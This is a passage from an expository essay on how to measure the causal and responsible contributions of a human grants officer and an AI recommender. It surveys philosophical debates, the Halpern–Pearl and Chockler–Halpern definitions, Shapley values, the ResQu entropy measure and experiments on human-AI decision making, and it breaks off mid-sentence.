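Kaiserman uses the name "pie fallacy" for the idea that responsibility is divided like a pie, so that a bigger slice for one person leaves less for everyone else. An assassin whose bullet was enough to kill the victim doesn't become less responsible because another assassin's bullet was also enough. The assassin in *Hardy Victim* is less responsible, but only because his own shot contributed less to the death. He would be no more responsible if the other bullet had come from a gun that went off by accident on a shelf.

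Braham and van Hees's measure, combined with proportionality, implies the pie view, on which a fixed total of responsibility is divided among the parties. The measure gives each assassin in *Victim* a half, and would give each a third if there were three. On Kaiserman's measure, each shot was a complete cause by itself, so each assassin's contribution stays at 1 however many others shoot.

The officer's share of authorship and the AI's may not have to add up to 100 percent. Suppose she reads an application and decides to fund it, then opens the AI's report and finds that it recommends the same. Suppose also that the office would have funded the application on either her decision or the AI's recommendation alone. Giving her half the decision seems wrong, since she made it as fully as she would have if the AI had been switched off.

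In Nelson and colleagues' study, coauthors' estimates of their own shares added up to as much as 258 percent. The coauthors may have been partly counting work that overlapped, as well as flattering themselves. Shares of some things, such as royalties, must add up to 100 percent, but the rule for splitting them needn't reflect who wrote what.

### Ten units of pollution

Defenders of the sufficiency criterion argue that it does better in clear cases and so deserves more trust in puzzling ones like *Victim*. In their clear cases, companies dump chemicals in a river, and ten units are just enough to wipe out a species of fish.

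| Units dumped by each company | Was each company's dumping necessary? | Was each company's dumping sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | Yes | No |
| 10 (one company) | Yes | Yes |
| 5 and 5 | Yes | No |
| 10 and 10 | No | Yes |
| 10, 10 and 10 | No | Yes |

If one company dumps nine units of waste, another dumps one, and the fish die, the first company seems to have contributed more. But the fish would have survived if either company had dumped nothing, so both get the highest possible score on the necessity criterion. On the sufficiency criterion, nine units come much closer than one to being enough to kill the fish.

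When each company dumps ten units, contribution on the necessity criterion is again like a pie. A company's contribution falls when a third company starts dumping, because its own waste is then even further from being necessary. A polluter could therefore reduce its responsibility by inviting others to pollute. But some people's intuitions about voting support the idea that responsibility falls as more people contribute. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, who have their own formula for degrees of responsibility, think each voter is less responsible for an 11–0 result than for a 6–5 one. Defenders of sufficiency reply that when many people do something it starts to look normal, and that this may excuse them a little without making any of them less of a cause.

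They conclude that each assassin in *Victim* contributes more than each assassin in *Hardy Victim*. They explain why many people feel some pull the other way by saying that necessity matters, but only as a yes-or-no question. Each assassin in *Hardy Victim* could have prevented the death and deserves extra blame for not doing so. Neither assassin in *Victim* could have prevented it, and adding a third would make no difference, even though each shot would then be further from being necessary. Each assassin in *Hardy Victim* therefore makes a smaller causal contribution but has an extra ground for blame, which makes the moral comparison harder than the causal one.

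The claim about prevention is persuasive, and it fits what happened at NEH. McDonald objected to some of the terminations and they went ahead, whereas the grants officer could stop any grant by refusing to sign. A scale of contributions would miss this difference in kind. But the power to prevent an outcome can't be a sufficient test of authorship, since the technician who restarted the server could also have stopped the grants by leaving it off.

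The rest of the argument is weaker than it looks, because what counts as sufficient depends on what we treat as part of the circumstances. If nine units are already in the river, one more is enough to kill the fish. The nine-unit company contributes more only if we treat neither company's dumping as part of the circumstances. That choice is obvious for two polluters, but less obvious when an officer opens a file that already contains the AI's recommendation.

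### Is there anything to measure?

Sartorio concludes, more radically, from the conflict between the criteria that causal contributions don't come in degrees. If they did, she argues, several equally plausible criteria could measure them, and there would be no principled reason to favour one over another when they conflict. On her view, the question of whether the beans or the cilantro contributed more to the dish, all things considered, has no answer, and the impression that it has one is like an optical illusion. She infers that some theorists of war, who hold that civilians aren't liable to attack because they contribute so little to the fighting, need a different reason for that view.

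Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, replies that philosophers don't usually give up on something because theories of it conflict. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which actions are right, but hardly anyone infers that rightness is an illusion. Similarly, nobody concludes that there are no causes because theories of causation conflict. On a simple theory that a cause is whatever the effect wouldn't have happened without, neither shot in *Victim* caused the death, while on a theory that causes transfer energy to their effects, both did.

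Another objection in the literature is that causes can't differ in importance if each was necessary and none was enough. Demirtas answers with the example of a tank that needs ten gallons of water. Suzy pours in seven gallons, Timmy pours in three, and nobody else has any. Both were needed and neither could have filled the tank alone, but Suzy seems to have contributed more.

One moral objection to degrees of causation involves ten teenagers who push a boulder off a trapped climber. All ten are needed and all push as hard as they can, but one is slightly stronger than the rest. The objection is that if she contributed more to the rescue, she would implausibly deserve more praise. Demirtas points out that this follows only if praise must be proportional to causal contribution. Someone who rejects that conclusion can keep degrees of causation and give up proportionality.

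On that reply, degrees of causation would still exist, but they would no longer settle who deserves credit for a decision. The comparison with ethics also does not fully answer Sartorio's challenge. Utilitarians and Kantians each have arguments that the other side is wrong, but it is hard to say what mistake someone makes by favouring the cilantro.

Demirtas's positive case for degrees of causation is that rejecting them would leave too much to be explained in some other way. Historians ask whether nationalism was more of a cause of the First World War than militarism was, and courts divide liability. A high school student graduating with honours may feel that she owes this more to her maths teacher than to any of her other teachers, and respect that teacher accordingly.

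### Who contributed more, and more of what?

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) offer that explanation in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*. They accept that these practices are reasonable and that something in them comes in degrees, but deny that it is causation.

Suppose that two people each release ten litres of toxic liquid near a lake. All of the first person's liquid reaches the water, but only a drop of the second person's does, because the rest evaporates. The first person is surely more to blame. We could say that he was *more of a cause* of the pollution, but we could also say that he *caused more pollution*, in which case the difference in degree is in the amount of pollution rather than in causation.

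Not every effect can be divided like this. If two people beat a third to death, neither caused more of the death than the other. But one may have hit harder or done more of the planning, and Baron and colleagues say we can appeal to those facts directly. They make the same argument about two directors who bankrupted a company. One lost a million dollars through the mild carelessness that many directors get away with, while the other lost a hundred thousand by taking out unauthorised loans and skipping basic checks. If the second director seems more liable, that is because he was more negligent, and negligence also comes in degrees.

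They generalise this into a strategy they call "cutting out the middleman":

1. Someone says that X is more responsible than Y because X was more of a cause.
2. We ask what made X more of a cause.
3. The answer has to mention something else that comes in degrees, such as how close X's action came to being necessary or sufficient, how much energy it transferred, or how near it was in time.
4. Whatever that is, it can explain the difference in responsibility directly, and "more of a cause" drops out.

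The obvious worry is that the same reasoning would let us do without almost anything. If causation is just a matter of what would have happened otherwise, we could do without causation too. Baron and colleagues concede that they have so far shown only that we *can* do without degrees. To show that we should, they turn to the writing of their own paper.

They ask us to suppose that a paper has three authors. A supplied the guiding idea, without which there might have been no paper, but did almost no work on it. B put in most of the hours, on tasks that almost anyone could have done, such as chasing references and tidying the bibliography. C wrote most of the words. The largest contributor is A if we measure by necessity, may be B if we measure by sufficiency, and is C if we count words. Each answer matters for something. The others may owe A the most gratitude, and may also think that A should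 do the revisions, having done so little until then. They would reply "contributed more what?" to someone who asks whether one author contributed more than another, and they add that "more causing" does not help as an answer.

Perhaps the different measures could be combined into one overall ranking. Baron and colleagues' *argument from aggregation* says that they can't. If degrees of causation are to settle who is more responsible, they must rank all the causes of an outcome in a single order. That order would have to combine several separate rankings, such as necessity, sufficiency and effort. They think that any reasonable method of combining them should meet four conditions:

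1. It works whatever the separate rankings happen to be.
2. If every separate ranking puts one cause ahead of another, so does the overall ranking.
3. How two causes compare overall depends only on how those two compare on each measure, and not on any third cause.
4. No single measure always decides the result.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options into one complete ranking can meet conditions of this kind. Baron and colleagues replace the voters with measures and the options with causes.

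An invented case shows how the trouble arises. Suppose that a director also takes part in a grant decision, and that three measures rank the contributors like this:

| Measure | Most | Middle | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| How necessary the contribution was | Officer | AI | Director |
| How much text they wrote | AI | Director | Officer |
| How much they shaped the criteria | Director | Officer | AI |

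The officer ranks above the AI on two of the three measures, the AI ranks above the director on two, and the director ranks above the officer on two. Counting measures therefore produces a circular ranking. Arrow's theorem implies that any other method also breaks one of the conditions in some cases.

### What a defender of degrees can answer

A defender can point out that Arrow's theorem needs at least three options. If the only question is whether the officer or the AI contributed more, counting how many measures favour each of them meets all four conditions. The argument therefore has a gap when one person works with one AI system. The theorem applies again once a director, a second official or a software supplier is added to the comparison. Even with only two parties, someone still has to choose which measures to count.

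The theorem also concerns rankings, which leave out how far apart the contributors are. Someone could combine hours, words and necessity into one score by giving each a weight, as universities do with coursework and exams, but the weights would be hard to justify. A university can simply decide that the exam is worth 60 percent, whereas there is no agreed number of hours of checking references that equals one good idea. Two people who choose different weights may get opposite results without either being wrong about the facts.

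Perhaps nobody needs a complete ranking. An officer who studies all 100 files does at least as well on every plausible measure as one who opens six and signs the rest unread, and much better on some, so we can say she contributed more without weighing one measure against another. Baron and colleagues object that a ranking with gaps can't be used to divide responsibility. That may be true for a court that must split damages between two defendants, but an employer who only wants to know whether officers are doing their jobs can accept some gaps.

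The four conditions may also rule out degrees of moral responsibility, which Baron and colleagues want to keep. Moral responsibility seems to depend on several things that come in degrees, including how much control people had and how much they could foresee. If different measures of causation can't be combined into one ranking, it isn't clear how these can be. Baron and colleagues answer that we don't generally merge legal, moral and other kinds of responsibility into a single kind, but the difficulty arises within moral responsibility alone.

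Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reject the assumption that there must be one correct measure. Nutritionists disagree about how to score diets, yet they agree that poor diets cause chronic disease, and people can still choose what to eat. Someone with diabetes whose blood sugar has dropped needs to know which of many causes did most to lower it. She can use a measure of probability, timing or severity, depending on what she wants to prevent. Illari and colleagues also cite many experiments in which people give consistent graded judgments about causes, but they agree with the sceptics that degrees of causation can't set degrees of moral responsibility.

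Baron and colleagues reply to this kind of pluralism by asking why all these quantities deserve the name "degrees of causation". That dispute is partly about words. Both sides would let the co-authors record who had the idea, who put in the hours and who wrote the text, and both would be suspicious of a form that asked only for each author's percentage.

### Which event was the officer's contribution?

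The grants officer signed every decision. If nobody else could have signed, her signature was necessary for each of the 50 grants. Once the file was ready and the payment system was working, it was also sufficient. It therefore gets the highest possible score on both criteria, and on Kaiserman's measure too, because it was enough without the AI's recommendation. If her signature is her contribution, she was as much a cause of every grant as anyone can be, including the grants whose files she never opened.

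Yet 94 of the AI's 100 recommendations stood, which hardly suggests that she made all the decisions and the AI made none. The verdict changes with the event that we count as her contribution:

| What counts as her contribution | Her causal share |
|---|---|
| Signing the decisions | As high as possible for all 50 grants |
| Reversing recommendations | Decisive in six cases, absent from the other 94 |
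| Writing two of the five criteria | Part of the cause of every score, but the record doesn't show how large a part |
| Reading the files | Unknown, because the record doesn't show what she read |

None of these rows is a mistake, since signing belongs to the adoption of the decisions and writing criteria to their content.

Which party looks like the cause also depends on what we treat as background. Suppose that she signs whatever the AI recommends unless something looks badly wrong. Her signature can look like the whole cause of the applicant's funding if we take the recommendation for granted, and the recommendation can look like the whole cause if we take her habit of signing for granted. A manager who says that "a human makes every decision" treats the AI's recommendation as background, while a critic who says that "the algorithm decides" treats the human's approval that way.

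The signature made less difference to the 50 rejections. A formal rejection required it, but if she had signed nothing, those applicants still wouldn't have received a grant, which is probably what they care about. Stating her causal share therefore requires choosing the effect as well as the cause, since her signature was necessary for the rejection letter but not for the lack of a grant.

Looking at all 100 cases together avoids some of these problems. Baron and colleagues do not object to degrees in general causal claims, such as the claim that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease in a population than obesity is. An auditor could likewise ask how strongly the AI's recommendations affect outcomes across the office. The 94 percent agreement doesn't measure that, but the auditor could randomly alter some recommendations, in a trial with no real money at stake, and see how often her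 decisions change with them.

Such a test would measure how much she relies on the AI in general. It wouldn't show whether reading one particular file made a difference, because that depends on what would have happened to that application if she hadn't read it.

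## Counterfactual dependence: what would have changed without the human

Courts ask a similar question about injuries. Under the *but-for test*, an act caused an injury if the injury wouldn't have happened without the act. An outcome counterfactually depends on anything that passes this test. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases and traces the idea back to David Hume.

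If the AI's recommendations had taken effect without the grants officer, the six decisions she reversed would have come out differently and the other 94 would have been the same. On the but-for test, she made no difference to those 94, even if she spent a day on each file.

### Causes with a backup

The but-for test fails in cases of *overdetermination*, in which two or more causes are each enough to produce the outcome. In *Victim*, it implies that neither assassin's shot caused the death. If lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down, the test implies that neither caused the fire.

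*Preemption* is harder to handle. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw broke the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

Suppose a grants office uses an AI whose recommendation on an application takes effect on Friday unless an officer has already ruled on it. An officer studies an application and funds it on Wednesday. The AI had also recommended funding, so the applicant would have received the money anyway, but the officer's decision is the one that took effect.

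Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl repaired the test using *structural causal models*. Such a model lists variables and gives an equation for how each one depends on the others. For the forest fire, let L, M and F be 1 if there is lightning, a match or a fire, respectively, and 0 otherwise. Then F = max(L, M) if either cause is enough, and F = min(L, M) if the wood is so wet that it takes both. To find what would have happened without the match, we set M to 0, keep the other equations the same and recalculate F.

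On their definition, A caused B if three conditions hold:

1. A and B both happened.
2. B would have depended on A under some *contingency*, meaning some setting of the other variables. The contingency can't do A's work for it, so B must still happen under it when A is present, even if we keep any of the events leading from A to B as they actually were.
3. A includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a match and sneezing isn't a cause of the fire, because the sneeze adds nothing.

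The lightning passes because the fire would have depended on it if nobody had dropped a match. The match passes for the matching reason.

For the Friday deadline, the model needs a variable for whether the AI's recommendation took effect. In this case, the recommendation did not take effect. If we hold that fixed and remove the officer's decision, there is no grant, so her decision was a cause. The AI's recommendation was not a cause, because it never took effect. A cruder model without that variable would count both as causes.

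Halpern accepts that something is a cause only relative to a model, and that there may be no single right model. He sees this as an advantage, because people can then argue about which model describes the situation better. In an office, part of that argument is about checkable facts, such as what the software does when nobody responds.

### How far a contribution was from being decisive

Being a cause is still a yes-or-no matter on this definition. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale:

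degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the contribution. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0.

Suppose a candidate wins 11–0. One voter switching sides wouldn't change the outcome. Any one supporter's vote would become decisive only if five others switched, making the result 6–5. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so they aren't shares of a whole.

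When the officer and the AI both favour a grant, their degrees depend on the office's rules:

| Rule | Officer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Either approval is enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both approvals are necessary | 1 | 1 |
| The AI's recommendation takes effect only if no officer rules by Friday | 1 or 1/2 | 0 |

The officer's degree in the last row depends on which contingencies we allow. Her degree is 1 if we allow a case where she doesn't rule and the AI's recommendation still doesn't take effect, but the office doesn't work that way. If we exclude that case, we have to change the AI's recommendation first, so k is 1 and her degree is 1/2.

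Halpern calls the formula naive. If one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, and both can split their votes, the formula gives the second voter a responsibility of 1/2. He would get the same with one vote against 1,000. Halpern considers giving the variables weights, or using 1/2ᵏ so that responsibility falls faster as k grows. Counting changes has a similar weakness in a grants office, where rewriting all the AI's criteria and altering one score might each count as one change.

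Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what she believed. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Neither measure covers intentions, so Chockler and Halpern don't offer them as complete accounts of moral responsibility.

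### What to imagine in the officer's place

The *baseline* is whatever we imagine in place of the human contribution. For the grants officer, the choice of baseline matters more than the choice of formula:

| What happens without her | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| The AI's recommendations take effect | 6 |
| No decision goes out | 100 |
| A colleague makes five of the same six reversals and no others | 1 |

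She does the same work in all three rows. The first figure also holds only if the AI keeps using her two criteria. Without them, many more of its recommendations might have been different.

Baseball statisticians use something like the third baseline to calculate a player's *wins above replacement*, the number of extra wins the team gets from him compared with an ordinary substitute. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, found that people judge responsibility similarly. In their experiments, a village needed a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor to build a ship. Participants learned how many other villagers could have done each job and, in later experiments, how likely those villagers were to be available. They held a helper more responsible for the ship when the helper would have been harder to replace.

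That doesn't suit authorship, though it is a sensible way to decide whom to hire. If a colleague would have written the same rejection letter, the officer still wrote the letter that went out. Her authorship also shouldn't shrink because someone competent has joined the office. And an officer who signs an unfair rejection can't disown it by saying the colleague would have signed it too. Wu and Gerstenberg note that people often use this excuse.

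The second baseline measures only her power over whether decisions take effect, so an officer who read nothing would also get 100.

The first baseline is the best of the three for measuring her share in the content. She made the decisions with the AI, and the colleague had no part in them, so it makes sense to remove only her work and keep the AI's. The result is a count of what she changed, which may differ from what she decided.

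Other baselines are possible. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides credit among the successive actions of an AI agent in training and makes the choice of baseline explicit. The baseline can be a random action, what some fixed policy would have done, or what the same agent usually does. For the officer, these would be a coin toss, the office's standard procedure and her own habits. Her own habits would be an especially poor baseline for authorship, because she would get no credit for catching a kind of mistake she always catches.

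### The Shapley value

Counting changed decisions also treats a good reversal and a bad one alike. Another approach is to ask how much each party improved the results. Suppose that someone could check which of the 100 decisions were correct, and that the totals were these:

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nobody (chance) | 50 |
| Officer alone | 75 |
| AI alone | 85 |
| Officer and AI together | 89 |

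Together they gain 39 correct decisions over chance. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a gain like this by imagining that the parties join one at a time. Each party gets credit for what it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order:

| Order of joining | Officer adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Officer, then AI | 75 − 50 = 25 | 89 − 75 = 14 |
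| AI, then officer | 89 − 85 = 4 | 85 − 50 = 35 |
| Average | 14.5 | 24.5 |

So the officer gets 14.5 of the 39 and the AI gets 24.5. Separately, the officer would gain 25 and the AI 35, for a total of 60, but together they gain only 39. The difference of 21 is overlap, and the Shapley value subtracts half of it from each one's separate gain.

Averaging over orders may look arbitrary, but Shapley showed that it is the only method that meets four conditions:

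1. The credits add up to the whole gain.
2. A party that never adds anything gets nothing.
3. Parties that always add the same amount get the same credit.
4. The credit for two results combined is the sum of the credits for each.

In this office the officer actually does come last, because she reviews the AI's work, and counting her last credits her with only 4 correct decisions. That is the right number for a manager who wants to know what the office would lose by letting the AI decide alone, but it is a bad measure of how well the officer judges applications, since she would get 75 right without help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the same effect in reverse, where an AI system can be useful to a novice but add almost nothing for an expert who already has the same information.

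Her credit also depends on how good the AI is. If a new version got 89 right on its own and the joint total stayed at 89, her last-place credit would fall from 4 to 0 and her Shapley value from 14.5 to 12.5, even though she could judge applications as well as before.

The Shapley value here measures added accuracy, not authorship. Her six reversals produced a net gain of four, so five must have been right and one wrong. The wrong one lowers her score, but it was as much her decision as the other five. If three had been right and three wrong, she would have added nothing when counted last, even though she would have changed the results for six applicants.

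The calculation also leaves out who wrote the criteria, who had the authority to decide and whether she read the files. It requires a correct answer for every application, which grants offices rarely have. They may not learn for years whether a project was worth funding, and they never see what the rejected projects would have achieved.

### Conversations, sequences and shared credit

The Shapley calculation treats "AI alone" and "officer alone" as stable quantities, but in a conversation the AI's answers depend partly on what the person asks. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two AI models from 2024, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, the people were right 55.5 percent of the time, GPT-4o 71 percent and Llama-3.1-8B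 39 percent.

Riedl and Weidmann estimated that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16. Copying the AI's answers can't explain the whole gain, because people also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself. In a second dataset, however, 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI system and couldn't discuss it. On every question where that advice was wrong, people did worse with it than without it.

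The grants officer's position is closer to the second case, since she receives finished scores and recommendations. It is fairly clear what the AI would have done without her. This is harder to determine when someone has spent an hour questioning a chatbot, because without that person the AI would not have received the questions that led to its answers.

Long sequences of decisions raise a related problem, because changing one action also changes what everyone does afterwards. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommended one of eight treatments and a simulated clinician either accepted it or chose another. In 600 cases where treatment failed, the researchers found 8,728 single actions where a different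 choice by the clinician or the AI would very probably have led to success.

They then split the effect of each change into two parts. One part came from the change in the patient's condition, and the other from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards. They used the Shapley value to divide the second part between the clinician and the AI. Simpler estimates of the clinician's and the AI's effects didn't add up to the total, and were off by as much as 95 percent.

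In one case, the patient would have had an 82 percent chance of successful treatment if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. Part of that effect depended on what the AI would have recommended later, which a clinician new to the system might not be able to predict. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that such a clinician should get 73.5 percent of the blame for the action instead of all of it. The exact figure comes from a simulation whose rules the researchers knew. A hospital would have to estimate the effect of an override, and different assumptions could fit its records equally well.

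Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, use the opposite baseline, in which the human decides alone. They tested it on chest X-rays for pneumonia. A weaker AI model made the diagnosis when it was confident and passed the case on when it wasn't. A stronger AI model played the part of the doctor, so the results don't show how real doctors would have done. The joint system made 158 errors:

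| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible, on their account |
|---|---|---|
| The "doctor" alone would have got it right | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on |
| The "doctor" alone would also have got it wrong, and never saw the case | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on |
| The "doctor" alone would also have got it wrong, and did see the case | 2 | The doctor |

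Referring any of the 83 cases in the middle row to a human wouldn't have changed the result. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designers responsible, because the AI should have asked for help. That seems reasonable, but it means that their account relies on a standard for how the system ought to behave as well as on counterfactual dependence.

Formulas for credit can also change what people do. In *It Pays to Brag?* (2026), Doron-Arad and Mossel consider whether credit should reflect only the way someone actually produced a piece of work or also the other ways of producing it. Suppose an officer can write her own assessment, which is worth 1 to the office, or adopt the AI's, which is worth 10 and to which she contributed nothing. The Shapley value gives her 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so she gets more credit for choosing the worse assessment. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove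 that this conflict between credit and value affects a family of credit rules that satisfy a few basic fairness conditions.

Their proof also shows that this can be avoided by dropping one of those conditions and dividing the value equally among everyone who could have contributed to some version of the work. The officer would then do best by choosing the better assessment. But the rule also credits people whose work nobody used, which makes it useless as a record of who made what. Rewarding officers for every reversal would create a cruder version of the same problem, because they would earn nothing for agreeing with a good recommendation.

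### The officer who agrees

The main objection to using counterfactual dependence as a test of authorship is that people who think carefully and agree with the AI would fail it. Suppose that the officer spends an afternoon on an application, weighs the arguments on both sides and concludes, like the AI, that it deserves the money. She seems to have made the decision, even though the result would have been the same if the AI had decided alone.

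In the simulation, the clinician's share of the effect falls to zero as trust in the AI becomes complete. But the simulation represents trust only by how often the clinician overrides the AI. The measure therefore cannot distinguish a clinician who examines every patient and always agrees with the AI from one who agrees without examining anyone.

One reply is that the officer, unlike McDonald, could have refused. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) counts someone as responsible for an outcome if they had an action available that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. The officer had such an action for every grant, even when she agreed with the AI.

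But the officer who signs without reading has the same power to refuse. An officer can also seem to decide without that power, as in the earlier case of the director who would have overruled her but never needed to. The power to refuse is good evidence of who could have controlled a decision, but it doesn't show who used that control.

Halpern and Pearl's contingencies give a better answer. Suppose the officer would have funded this application even if the AI had recommended rejecting it, but only because she read it. If she hadn't read it, she would have signed whatever the AI recommended. Her reading didn't change the actual outcome, because the AI also recommended funding. But if we change the AI's recommendation, the grant depends on her reading. So her reading was a cause, and since it takes one change to make it decisive, its degree of responsibility is 1/2. The AI's recommendation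 also gets 1/2, because the grant would have depended on it if she hadn't read the application.

An officer who reads for just as long but always defers to the AI gets 0 for her reading, because it would have made no difference whatever the AI had recommended. This distinction seems right, because her contribution depends on whether her judgment would have held up against a different recommendation. The hours she spent and the reversals she made are only indirect evidence of that.

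Halpern's 2014 version of the definition complicates this by allowing only contingencies that are at least as normal as what actually happened. If the AI is right 85 times out of 100, someone could argue that a mistaken recommendation is too abnormal to consider, and the officer's reading would then no longer count as a cause. But offices employ people to check recommendations because of these unusual cases, so it would be odd to exclude them when judging what the checking contributed.

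The objection therefore defeats any rule that a person must have changed a decision to be its author. Counting changes is still useful evidence of whether the person was checking. If the AI alone makes 15 mistakes in every 100 decisions, an officer who never reverses it either shares all its mistakes or isn't really checking. The grants officer caught five of the 15, which is some reason to think she was reading at least part of the time, but it is little evidence that she read any particular file among the 94.

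Standing by a decision whatever the AI recommends isn't enough either. An officer who funds every applicant, or every applicant from her old university, will do so no matter what the AI recommends. To find out whether an officer was judging the applications, someone would also have to change the applications, for example by making a budget unrealistic, and see whether her decisions changed.

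## Information measures of the human share

If an officer always follows the AI's recommendation, anyone who knows the recommendation also knows her decision. The more often she departs from it, the less it reveals about her decision. Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can quantify how much it reveals.

### Uncertainty in bits

*Entropy* measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is before anyone knows it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, because there is nothing to find out. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time comes in between, at 0.47 bits, since a guess of heads will usually be right. The general formula is:

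H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of an outcome x, and Σ means adding up the results for all the possible outcomes.

*Conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty that remains about one thing once we know another. Suppose a friend glimpses a fair coin and says how it landed, and she is right 94 percent of the time. After she says "heads", the coin is as uncertain as one that lands heads 94 percent of the time, which has an entropy of 0.33 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so her report has removed 0.67 bits, which is the *mutual information* between the coin and the report.

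### The ResQu model

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses conditional entropy to measure how much of an outcome comes from the person. Douer and Meyer call this "causal responsibility", meaning contribution rather than blame.

Their model follows a decision through four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The person's share is the uncertainty about the final action that remains for someone who knows everything the automation did, divided by the total uncertainty about that action:

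Resp(Z) = H(Z / Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the final action. Y₁ to Yₘ are the automation's observations, Yₐ is its analysis, and Yₛ is the action it selected. The slash inside the brackets means "given". The share is 0 if the automation's variables completely determine the action, and 1 if they don't help predict it.

The formula depends on three assumptions:

1. The system is *stationary*, so its probabilities don't change over time. An officer who is still learning the job would break this assumption.
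2. It is *ergodic*, which roughly means that a long enough record reveals those probabilities.
3. It has no internal noise, so any uncertainty that the automation's variables leave must come from the person.

When the automation makes a single yes-or-no recommendation, Y, and the person's choice, X, settles the outcome, the formula becomes simpler:

Resp(Z) = H(X / Y) ÷ H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X)

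H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the decision and the recommendation together. The grants officer funds half of the applications, so H(X) is 1 bit. The AI recommends funding half, so H(Y) is also 1 bit. The four combinations of recommendation and decision have probabilities of 0.47, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.47, so H(X,Y) is 1.33 bits. Her share is therefore (1.33 − 1) ÷ 1, or 0.33.

It may seem strange that reversing 6 percent of the recommendations gives her 33 percent of the contribution. Entropy rises steeply at first, so rare departures count for a lot. For officers who reverse equally often in both directions, the shares are:

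| Recommendations reversed | Officer's share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 6% | 0.33 |
| 11% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 94% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 |

An officer who reverses half of the AI's recommendations gets the full human share, because knowing a recommendation doesn't help us predict her decision. If she reverses all of them, her share falls to zero, because we can then predict every decision. That makes sense for a measure of independence from the AI, but it is an odd description of someone who rejects all its advice.

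### What a rational person would contribute

The formula applies to either what people actually did or what an ideally rational person would do. For the ideal case, Douer and Meyer assume that the person and the automation have separate evidence and the same priorities, and that the person knows how accurate the automation is. They measure accuracy as *detection sensitivity*, which is how well a person or system can tell two kinds of case apart. If the automation's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, the person's share falls below 20 percent, and if it is more than three times the person's, the share is close to zero.

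These assumptions also give a prediction for the grants officer. In the example for the Shapley value, she would get 75 of the 100 decisions right on her own, and the AI would get 85. If half of the applications deserve funding and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should reverse a recommendation only when her own evidence outweighs it. That should happen in about six cases out of 100, so her theoretical share is also about 0.33.

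The human share also depends on the person's priorities. When the automation was three times as sensitive as the person but the two weighed mistakes very differently, the calculated share rose from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. An officer who worries far more about wasted money than the AI's designers did has good reason to overrule it more often, even if its assessments of applications are better than hers.

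Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon that finds and classifies targets. They show that if the operator makes the same choices, the operator's share is the same whether the weapon needs approval to fire or fires unless the operator stops it. Similarly, an officer who must sign every grant would get the same share as one who only has until Friday to object before a grant takes effect, provided they reverse the same decisions. ResQu therefore measures the human's contribution to the content of decisions, regardless of who has to adopt them. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human "in the loop" doesn't ensure that the human has much influence.

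### Experiments with rectangles

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who acted as factory quality inspectors. In each round, a student saw a rectangle representing an item and had to accept or reject it. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped, so students could not be sure which kind they were seeing. A small square provided a second classification, turning red for "defective" or green for "intact".

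The researchers made the task harder for half of the students by increasing the overlap. Every student did 100 rounds with an accurate aid and 100 with a less accurate one. The accurate aid caught 87 percent of defective items and wrongly flagged 13 percent of intact ones. The less accurate aid caught 69 percent and wrongly flagged 31 percent. Students won a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

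Afterwards, the students rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers compared these ratings with the theoretical share of an ideally rational person and with the share they measured from the students' choices:

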